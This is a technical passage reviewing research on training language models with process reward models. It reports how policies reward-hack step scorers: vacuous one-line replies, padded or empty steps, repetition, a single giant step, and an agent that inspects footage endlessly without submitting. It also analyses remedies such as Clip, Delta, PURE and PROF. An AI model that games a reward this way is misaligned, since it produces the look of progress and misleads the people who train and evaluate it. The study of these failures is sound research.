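Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. The PRM supplied the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%, or about one of the thirty problems.

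With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had collapsed to giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is essentially the same as the vacuous line in the earlier example, which scores well when step scores are combined by taking their minimum.

The Skywork policy kept writing elaborate mathematics, so the researchers tried to separate style from content. They took its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and reworded them while keeping the mathematics the same. The untrained policy's solutions had a mean score of 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

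(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to stylistic shortcuts. That holds only if rewording removes nothing except style, and they did not run the obvious control of rewording the untrained policy's solutions too. The edits in the table cannot replace that control, because they concern the 7-billion-parameter Skywork scorer and ordinary solutions, whereas this text had been optimized against the smaller scorer. The other 57% survived rewording, but accuracy hardly changed, so most of it must reflect content that scores well without being right, rather than better reasoning.

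The paper concludes that current PRMs function as fluency detectors and not as verifiers of reasoning. Its own edits are evidence against so strong a claim. Changing the numbers in a question doesn't affect the solution's fluency, yet it lowered the score by 0.85 with Qwen and 0.45 with Skywork. The scorers do check more than fluency, but unevenly, and training can exploit what they miss.

The training runs are also a poor test of whether a policy can learn from step scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never solves an AIME problem, so even a perfect scorer would have had very few correct solutions to reinforce, and accuracy would probably have stayed low. In the Skywork run, the reward is more informative than the accuracy, because a scorer that estimates the chance of success should not give 0.8 to solutions that are nearly all wrong. The Qwen scorer arguably made no mistake, since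 the sentence it rewarded contains no error, and the problem was using "no wrong step so far" as the whole reward.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained policies on problems from the harder levels of MATH, which the policies could often solve. They compared two scorers built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The other was trained on the same solutions without labels, using the probabilities that the underlying language model assigned to "+" and "−" marks after each step, judged over several solutions at once. Both scorers then supplied rewards through PURE, the approximate-minimum method of Cheng and colleagues.

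The human-labeled scorer reproduced the collapse, in under 50 iterations with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and after several hundred with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Both policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which still scored about 0.65. With the unlabeled scorer, neither policy showed signs of reward hacking, even without an outcome reward. On MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test, the larger policy reached 82.9%, compared with 80.1% when trained on final answers alone, and the smaller one reached 73.5%, compared with 70.0%.

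So training on step scores alone does not always cause collapse, but collapse is not rare either, because a third policy, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both scorers. With the scorer that used human labels, it wrote empty replies from about iteration 30. With the other scorer, it began at about iteration 100 to write one sensible opening step and stop, which earned scores of 0.94 to 0.99 in the published examples.

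Gadetsky and colleagues then traced part of the difference to the labels. They trained a new scorer with ordinary supervision on step labels from the unlabeled scorer. The policy stopped giving empty replies and instead packed an entire solution into one long step. The form of the exploit seems to depend more on which steps the training data marks as good than on the training method. A scorer's accuracy at finding errors is a weaker guide to exploitation. On ProcessBench, the unlabeled scorer averaged about 48 on F1, a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions, while the Qwen scorer that collapsed in Tiwari and colleagues' run averages about 73.

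### Where the scorers' errors come from

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, are labeled correct, although only 14.2% of the complete solutions are correct. A wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. Standard training fits each step's label separately, so a scorer can perform well by favoring "correct".

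On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment, the Qwen scorer accepted 69.3% of incorrect steps and rejected 4.3% of correct ones. Such a bias toward accepting steps is common, but GenPRM-7B, a PRM that writes out a verdict on each step, accepted only about 26% of incorrect steps and rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, one correct and one not. If their scores are r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

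−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a correct step scores 0.85 and a subtly wrong alternative 0.80. Ordinary training treats the 0.80 as a large error on its own and pushes it toward zero, along with whatever sound reasoning the two steps share. The paired loss only widens the gap between them. To obtain more pairs without new annotation, the team used later steps of a solution as wrong continuations of its earlier part, since they arrive too soon. This enlarged the set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000, at the risk of teaching the scorer to reject legitimate shortcuts. Training moved from easy pairs to hard ones.

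PRISM, which combines the paired loss with the enlarged data, cut the Qwen scorer's false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised its false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. The false-positive rate was 61.1% with the paired loss on a small dataset and 67.0% with the ordinary loss on the enlarged data.

Monte Carlo labels also contain errors. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared them with human judgments in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They labeled steps from the PRM800K test set by the lenient hard rule, which counts a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. The labels agreed with the human ones for only 61 to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. It fails less often after a valid step, but it is also better at noticing and repairing an earlier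 mistake, which causes the mistaken step to be labeled good.

Xie and colleagues therefore had a second language model read each successful continuation. If the continuation explicitly corrected a step, they counted it as a failure for that step. With one 7-billion-parameter completer, agreement with the human labels rose from 61% to 68%. They then retrained the scorer in rounds, replacing a label with the scorer's own output wherever the two differed by more than a threshold.

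Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones and 57.4 after retraining. In one flawed solution, the step that treats 481 as prime (it is 13 × 37) scored 88.9 out of 100 with the original scorer and 35.8 with the final one. In another, the score for a valid conversion from base 3 rose from 40.3 to 89.1.

The correction detects only mistakes that a continuation later revises, so it can miss errors in flawed-correct solutions. The false step in the mask problem would keep its good label, because a continuation can reach the right answer without retracting it. Xie and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown how much exploitation would fall with cleaner labels.

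Scorers also err on text unlike their training data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues) tested PRMs as guides for seven language models while they answered questions. The scorers helped mathematics models tuned to follow instructions, but failed to help reasoning models and sometimes made them worse. During training, a policy's text also moves away from the text its scorer was trained on.

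### Why false positives do more damage

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting bad steps is worse than rejecting good ones, and they prove it for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and a scorer picks one it accepts. Let *p* be the share of correct solutions and α the probability that the scorer accepts an incorrect one. If it never rejects a correct solution, accuracy for large N approaches

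p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With *p* at 0.3 and α at 0.5, this limit is 46% however many solutions the model writes, so more sampling does not make up for false positives. It does make up for false negatives. If the scorer instead accepts no incorrect solutions but rejects half of the correct ones, the chance that it accepts at least one correct solution rises from 73% with eight attempts to 99% with thirty-two.

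The theorem concerns a fixed model, so it does not directly cover training, which changes the solutions being scored. The argument that applies to training is that a policy can move toward any text the scorer overrates, but can often avoid a false negative by writing a valid step differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found this asymmetry in experiments that trained two models on sums of decimals with deliberately faulty answer checkers. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to get past the language detector with repetitive text, and both still improved at arithmetic. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

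Those checkers judged whole answers. False negatives do more harm with step scores, because a longer solution gives the scorer more chances to reject a correct step. If errors are independent, a correct twenty-step solution would have no steps wrongly rejected 42% of the time at the Qwen scorer's original rate, but only 7% of the time at PRISM's. Under a minimum rule, PRISM could therefore strengthen the incentive to write short solutions while weakening the incentive to write plausible mistakes.

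Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each scorer. PRISM gave higher accuracy than the original scorer on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%), AMC competition problems (9.6% against 3.6%) and MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%). Its accuracy was slightly lower on two harder sets, and both policies scored zero on AIME. The comparison omits the untrained policy, so we can't tell whether training with either scorer improved accuracy.

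### From an exploit to a trained policy

Failing to find more exploits is weak evidence that none remain. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 cells, each representing a kind of attack with a known severity. After they had repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining attack was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start. A test suite can therefore cover nearly every kind of attack and still miss a severe weakness that training would find.

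An exploit's existence also doesn't imply that a policy will adopt it when right answers are rewarded too. Egashira and colleagues came closest to testing this, with faulty checkers that rewarded trigger phrases as well as correct answers, though their experiments involved no step scores. The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained model already used the phrase and whether the phrase tended to accompany right or wrong answers. Common phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused collapse, while rare phrases that did so became rarer because the reward for correct answers worked against them. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. In one comparison, accepting near misses on only one side of the true answer did more harm than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers at the start.

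*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that earned reward because the tests were too weak, and finds the same characteristic errors in the output of the untrained models. Training changed how often these programs appeared among the accepted ones, but not the kinds of errors they contained. Sampling from the untrained policy may therefore reveal more about likely exploits than an optimized string does.

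An accurate answer check can also restore accuracy without removing the exploit. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at every tenth training step, the models that had stalled mostly recovered, but in most cases they kept using the trigger alongside correct arithmetic. Padding can likewise accompany a right answer. Training with Gadetsky and colleagues' human-labeled scorer still led to empty replies, which cannot contain a right answer, when a tenth of the training data also carried an outcome reward.

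## Training runs that add step scores to the final-answer reward

With an outcome reward, empty replies are less rewarding relative to finished solutions on problems the policy can solve, but the policy can still gain reward by padding. In October 2024, Gao and colleagues published the first detailed account of a policy trained on both rewards together, and versions of the failure they found recur in later experiments.

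### Padding with the answer checker in place

Their policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. They trained it with PPO for five epochs (passes through the data) on mathematics questions with reference answers. To build the PRM, they sampled sixteen solutions to each question from a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers among the samples. They labeled the steps by the lenient Monte Carlo rule, with eight continuations per step. The PRM started from the same model as the policy. The policy received a reward of 5 for a right answer, plus the PRM's score for each step.

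The table gives percent accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Figures are from the end of training unless the row names an earlier epoch.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
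| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Plus step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus normalized step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus normalized step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Adding raw step scores cut greedy accuracy to less than half its starting level within one epoch, while solutions grew longer, with more steps. In the published sample, the task is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution begins with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", which score between 0.93 and 0.98 although none of them contains a pattern, a formula or a number. Later steps are only a single word or an emoji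 and score between 0.12 and 0.20. The policy wrote so many of these later steps that the reward of 5 for a correct answer made little difference.

The normalized version, which rescales the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* does, failed more slowly. Accuracy stayed close to the outcome-only level for two epochs, began to drop in the third and ended at 12.36%. If the run had stopped after two epochs, the step scores would have seemed to have little effect on accuracy.

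Gao and colleagues then tested directly whether repetition raised the return. They made three edited versions of a solution to a word problem about sharing baseball cards. One added nonsense steps such as "Step done", one repeated a middle step, and one repeated the closing sentence that states the answer. They compared each version's return with the original's. With raw step scores, adding nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the return enormously.

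Two common remedies did not fully solve this. A length penalty, which subtracts from the reward for every step, still gave higher returns to solutions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step. Under both the penalty and length normalization, which divides each score by the number of steps, repeating the closing sentence enough times gave a solution a higher return than the original, presumably because a sentence stating the right answer scores well and raises the average. Clip and Delta both capped the return from nonsense steps and repeated middle steps, and under Clip the return fell as the repetition grew. The study tested these reward formulas on edited text and reports no training run with either length remedy.

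### A small gain once the padding is gone

Using Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse and raised greedy accuracy 0.86 points above training with the outcome reward alone, or about 43 more problems out of 5,000. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding step scores with Clip and Delta changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with an average of +0.36. Sampled accuracy improved more, by 0.41 to 1.84 points, with an average of +1.24. The chance of at least one right answer in sixteen attempts barely changed. The step rewards seem to have made the models somewhat more reliable on problems they could already solve, without helping them solve many new ones.

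For one of these models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, increasing the batch size helped more than adding the repaired step scores. With the outcome reward alone, using 4,096 questions per batch instead of 1,024 raised its greedy accuracy from 59.06% to 60.14%. Adding the repaired step scores then raised it to 60.54%.

The study gives no spread across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain this small is luck. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics processors, gives the usual calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ at the conventional 5% significance level, each method needs about

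n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points. Results on a 5,000-problem test may vary much less, but even if σ were 1 point, confirming a gain of 0.86 would take about 21 runs of each kind. The consistency across models is better evidence than any single difference. Sampled accuracy rose in all six, which would happen only once in 64 times if each result were a coin toss.

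The learned score for the whole solution made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that such a score is redundant during training because it estimates whether the answer is right, which the checker already determines. Step scores at least provide information that the checker doesn't.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Cheng and colleagues kept the step scores unchanged but used PURE's approximate-minimum rule to convert them into credit. Their PRM, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the human step labels of PRM800K, was good for its time. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, slightly above the best figure in the benchmark's own comparison. Using it to select among 1,024 attempts at each MATH problem by another 7-billion-parameter model gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt.

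Three policies were trained on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The first received only outcome rewards, the second only step scores, and the third step scores on every problem plus outcome rewards on a random tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of competition-level problems.

| Policy | Untrained | Outcome only | Step scores only | Step scores, answers for a tenth |
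|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

All the step-score results in the table use the approximate minimum. When Cheng and colleagues summed the scores instead, training collapsed at step 25, with or without the reference answers. By step 80 the average was around 30, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model. The minimum-based runs were still stable after 200 steps. The comparison holds the scorer fixed, so it is strong evidence that summation caused the early collapse.

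Runs that used step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Each of those steps takes more computation, however, because a 7-billion-parameter scorer must also read every rollout.

The most prominent result, 53.3 against 48.3, depends heavily on AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. The combined reward reached 82.5% on it and the outcome reward 60.0%. That difference of nine problems accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points, and the average gain on the other four tests was only 0.6. For the other two policies, the combined reward still leads when AMC23 is excluded, by 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by about 3.4 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although two AIME problems account for half of the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lead.

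The reported scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. Cheng and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, so a 500-step run gave them ten to choose from. Choosing the best one inflates every trained model's score to some extent, especially on tests with 30 or 40 problems. It also hides the fact that all the runs trained on step scores alone eventually ended in reward hacking. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, this happened at about step 270, when the share of right answers, which the program logged but did not reward, fell sharply while the step reward rose. The 49.3 must come from a checkpoint saved before that point.

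The temperature T sets how closely PURE approximates the minimum. On Qwen2.5-7B, changing T from 0.1 to either 0.01 or 1 lowered the average score by 2.8 points. The five scores given for T = 0.1 with the combined reward are identical to those for step scores alone in the main comparison, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

Training was about as stable as with outcome rewards alone when a tenth of the problems had reference answers, so Cheng and colleagues recommend a small share of checked answers as a practical defense. Later results suggest this defense is less dependable. When Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE with their own human-labeled scorer, two of three policies began exploiting the scorer too early to be evaluated, and reference answers for a tenth of the data did not prevent empty replies. The minimum rule can delay exploitation, but the length of the delay depends on the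 scorer.

### What the policies learned to write

Cheng and colleagues describe three exploits and trace each to a different part of the training setup. Under summed credit, the policy learned to think without solving. In one example it has to compute

1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°,

which equals 12. The response has seven neatly headed steps. Each proposes an identity or a rearrangement, and the last proposes adding up the results to get the final value. No step substitutes a number and no answer appears. The opening steps in the padded solution about the sequence have the same character. They contain little that is false, so a scorer that looks only for mistakes has little to mark down. Cheng and colleagues blame the way summation favors planning steps, but they add that learning a rewarded pattern can be useful, since habits such as checking and backtracking improve reasoning.

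The policy wrote one giant step when the baseline penalized solutions with more steps. The program started a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. The published example asks for the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. The policy correctly states that this median is also the altitude, but then chooses coordinates that put a right angle at the top and gets √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. The PRM gave the entire text a single score, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues avoided this exploit by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum permitted length, which is the same for every response.

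Training on step scores alone usually ended in the empty or irrelevant replies described earlier. Cheng and colleagues consider this exploit inevitable with scorers that read from left to right. Besides adding reference answers, they suggest using generative PRMs, which write out an assessment and might detect that a response contains no solution.

Rahman and colleagues trained with a generative PRM and saw policies append solutions when the reward imposed no format. They also found that their PRM did poorly on solutions with many steps, flagging only a few as incorrect. Extra steps can therefore make the scorer less likely to detect a mistake, in addition to collecting reward or diluting the mistake.

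Repetition has also appeared outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques, using an outcome reward and a process reward for resembling human critiques. An early version of the process reward measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model responded by writing too many critiques. A revised version that also measured precision worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments first.

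### A collapse that began with correct answers

In one PURE run, reward and accuracy dropped abruptly at step 365, even though the reward used reference answers. Cheng and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B on the combined reward with the step rewards doubled. To find the cause, they measured whether each response hit the length limit and how repetitive it was, judged by the length of its repeated passages.

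Until step 360, training continued normally. Incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and no response that passed the checker was highly repetitive or cut off. At step 361, a few such responses passed. Five updates later the policy had collapsed, and by step 380 long, repetitive text had become far more common in both correct and incorrect responses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the "pseudo-positive" responses, those that passed despite these flaws, caused the collapse. The checker tests only the answer, so it rewarded repetitive responses when their answers were correct, and the PRM did not penalize the repetition because its training data contained nothing similar.

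The timing fits this explanation, but the direct test was less clear. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive correct responses a reward of 0 instead of 1, training still collapsed. They think the policy switched to repeating itself in different words, which their measure could not detect. That is plausible, since a search for identical passages would miss near-synonyms. The repetitive responses could also have been an early symptom of a policy that was already becoming unstable. The result at least shows that an outcome reward and a PRM can both fail to penalize text that repeats itself without saying anything false.

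### Varying the weight on the steps

The doubled reward raises the question of how much weight the steps should have. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied it systematically with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained by GRPO on GSM8K. Their step reward did not come from a PRM. A program compared each step with the calculations in the reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. With λ as the weight on steps, the total was

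R = λ · (matching steps / all steps) + (1 − λ) · outcome.

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |

Most of the gain came when the step reward had a high weight. This differs sharply from the results with PRMs, probably because the step signal here is more accurate. The last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so the step reward already includes credit for getting it right. The step reward also gives partial credit when all five rollouts of a problem end in wrong answers. Outcome rewards give GRPO no learning signal in that case, which must be common for so small a model.

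A step-reward weight of 0.1 did worse than no step reward. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the two rewards, but each figure comes from one training run, as they acknowledge, so a bad run could explain the result equally well.

GPT-4o also judged solutions to 45 problems. It found the reasoning valid in 22% of the steps-only policy's solutions, compared with 40% for the outcome-only policy and 60% for λ = 0.9. The steps-only solutions were also the furthest from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only policy, despite the length penalty. These measurements contradict the paper's abstract, which reports that steps-only training gave higher step validity and a smaller deviation in length. The percentages are rough because there were so few problems, but they suggest that a policy can match many reference calculations, reach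 the right answer more often and still write reasoning that contradicts itself.

### Agents that gather evidence and do not finish

An agent may spend dozens of turns on actions such as running commands or opening files before it produces anything a checker can grade, so step rewards should be most useful for agents. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on film trailer editing, where a fixed weight on the step rewards helped at first but later did harm.

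The agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, had four kinds of task: choosing clips, putting them in order, trimming them, and finishing the edit with sound and transitions. The 716 training tasks came from 43 films, and the 81 test tasks came from 6 others. Programs or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the finished work, and sometimes both did. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1, and the average was the step score. It was given the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning.

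Each turn's advantage was

A = A_outcome + λ · A_step,

where A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole rollout, and A_step compares the turn's score with scores at the same turn in other rollouts of the task. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another started from the first run's checkpoint at update 20, reduced λ to zero by update 30 and then trained on outcomes alone. The reduction follows a cubic curve, so most of it comes early. By update 25, λ was already down to 0.0625.

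| Training | Overall score | Choosing clips | Finishing the edit | Turns | Tool calls | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Decayed step weight | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more and more footage and often reached its limit on turns or text before delivering anything. On the three shorter kinds of task, it took on average more than twice as many turns as with outcome-only training. Its score for choosing clips fell well below the untrained agent's.

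Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge encouraged habits, such as looking at the footage and checking its work, that help the agent early in training but waste the budget when overdone. The judge's instructions suggest a more specific reason. A turn earned +1 if it produced new information relevant to the task, but routine file operations earned 0, and writing a valid file was not enough to earn credit. Because the agent submits its work by writing a file, looking at one more clip could earn a higher score than submitting the result. The instructions penalized repetition only when the agent ran an identical command with the same output for three turns in a row and the work was clearly redundant, so the agent could easily avoid the penalty by looking at something new.

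Reducing the weight to zero removed most of the damage and kept some of the benefit. The largest gain over outcome-only training was on finishing the edit, from 0.201 to 0.293. On the three shorter kinds of task, the averages were almost the same, at 0.568 and 0.559. The difference may arise because an outcome reward rewards or penalizes all the turns of a rollout together. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the untrained agent's work, good and bad turns were most evenly mixed within rollouts of the finishing task.

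Both step-weighted runs share their first 20 updates, so the difference between them must have arisen afterward. But each run used a single training seed, and the researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. With another scorer, the same schedule might reduce the weight too late. Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed within its first epoch, which would leave little early benefit to preserve.

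Verma's book describes a similar failure in agents that complete forms on websites. If every filled field earns a reward, the agent learns to keep filling fields and never submits the form. Verma presents this as a lesson from practice and gives no measurements. The book does include numbers for a related case, a search agent rewarded for the quality of its answers, with separate terms for citing evidence, limiting cost and avoiding redundant searches. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The extra terms scored the agent's behavior as a whole rather than individual steps, but they failed in the same way, because the agent could improve them without getting more answers right.

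*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which trains agents with rewards that partly depend on a language model's judgment, warns of another shortcut. If the judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retry, an agent can run the same test command several times. To guard against this, the paper uses a program that checks each tool call for such patterns and assigns −1 or 0, so, like Clip, it can only lower the reward.

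Not every agent exploits its step rewards. In *TRIAGE* (2026), adding a plain step score from a language-model judge raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to 84.8%, from 79.6% with GRPO on outcomes alone. Two other results in the comparison rose by 2.6 and 2.0 points, and the uncertainty ranges were about as large as the gains. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that step rewards learned during training helped more than the fixed step penalties built into a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which helped little. It recommends tying credit for steps to final success, so that an agent cannot earn reward for promising moves that lead nowhere.

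### Summation or the scorer

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. Cheng and colleagues blame summation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, adopts their diagnosis and credits the minimum rule with suppressing reward hacking. In its report on R1, DeepSeek blames the scorer and calls reward hacking inevitable once a model-based PRM supplies rewards. Replacing summation with a better formula should be enough if summation is the cause, but would only delay the failures if the scorer is.

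The evidence that summing step scores causes collapse is that a run using the sum collapsed at step 25, while training with the same scorer stayed stable for more than 200 steps when the reward used the minimum step score instead. Gao and colleagues' results support a slightly broader explanation, that training collapses when extra steps can raise the total without limit. Clip and Delta keep the sum but prevent this unlimited increase, and both prevented the collapse.

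Summing step scores cannot be the whole cause of exploitation, because exploitation also occurs without it. Every PURE run that used the minimum rule and trained on step scores alone still ended in reward hacking. The trailer-editing experiment credited each turn only with its own score, but the agent still learned to collect evidence instead of finishing. Palandye and colleagues' steps-only policy had no learned scorer to exploit, but its solutions still moved further from the reference length.

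The formula for combining step scores seems to determine which exploit increases the reward and how soon the policy finds it. For example, summing the scores favors padding, while taking the minimum favors saying little. These exploits exist because the step reward measures something narrower than progress on the task, such as the absence of a mistake so far or the discovery of something new. A more accurate PRM would fix scoring errors, such as a score of 0.98 for "Understand pattern" if the label requires real progress, but avoiding mistakes would still not be the same as solving the problem.

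DeepSeek's "inevitable" is also stronger than these experiments support. Clip and Delta remained stable for five epochs, and PURE with some reference answers did so through most of its reported runs. But the policies had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, and the longest of these runs was planned for 1,000 updates. Several failures came late (in the third epoch with normalized scores, at step 270 with the minimum rule, and at step 365 with doubled step rewards), so a method that is stable for 500 steps could still fail in a longer run.

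In runs at this scale, adding summed raw PRM scores to the final-answer reward can ruin training, even when the reward for a right answer is five times that for a perfect step. Limiting or withdrawing the step reward can prevent this for the length of these experiments and sometimes speeds up learning, but most gains in final accuracy are small or come from single runs.

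## Training runs that use step scores to filter or gate

Clip, Delta and a decaying weight all limit how much step scores can add to the reward, but the policy can still gain by raising those scores. Other methods train on the outcome reward and use step scores only to decide which rollouts or steps it applies to. A filter discards some rollouts before the update, while a gate counts step scores only when a condition is met, such as a correct final answer.

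### How PROF filters rollouts

Ye and colleagues call their filter PROF, short for Process Consistency Filter. For each problem it works as follows:

1. The policy writes more rollouts than the update will use. In the main runs it writes eight, and the update uses four.
2. The answer checker splits them into right and wrong solutions.
3. The PRM scores every step, and the program takes each solution's mean. It subtracts 10 if the solution has only one step, or 30 or more.
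4. The program keeps right and wrong solutions in numbers as equal as possible.
5. Among the right solutions, it keeps those with the highest means. Among the wrong ones, a version called PROF-POS picks at random, while PROF-BOTH keeps those with the lowest means, so that training does not discourage the good steps in a near miss.
6. GRPO trains on the kept solutions with the outcome reward alone.

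The published formula reverses the sign of the mean for wrong solutions and then keeps the lowest values. Taken literally, this would keep the wrong solutions with the best steps. The paper's text describes the opposite. The invented example below follows the text and reuses some solutions from the earlier tables.

| Rollout | Answer | Steps | Mean step score | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | right | 4 | 0.875 | kept |
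| Flawed, padded | right | 10 | 0.86 | kept |
| Sound, different method | right | 5 | 0.84 | dropped |
| Flawed | right | 4 | 0.725 | dropped |
| Bare right answer | right | 1 | 0.95 − 10 | dropped |
| Late error | wrong | 6 | 0.80 | dropped |
| Early error | wrong | 5 | 0.55 | kept |
| Confused throughout | wrong | 7 | 0.40 | kept |

With two right and two wrong solutions left, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The step scores affect which solutions receive an update, but not its size. The penalty on single-step solutions removes the bare answer, which scored higher than the sound solution under several of the blended rewards. But padding still lifts the flawed solution past a sound one, which then contributes nothing to training.

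In a sample from an untrained model, dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the 50% a random cut would remove. The filter also has less to choose from on hard problems. If only two of the eight rollouts are right, PROF keeps both, even if their steps are flawed, and right answers are most likely to be lucky on hard problems.

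### PROF against blending

Ye and colleagues trained three policies on math problems from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. The table gives average percent accuracy on five test sets, with sixteen attempts at each problem.

| Policy | Untrained | Outcome only | Blending | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
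| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

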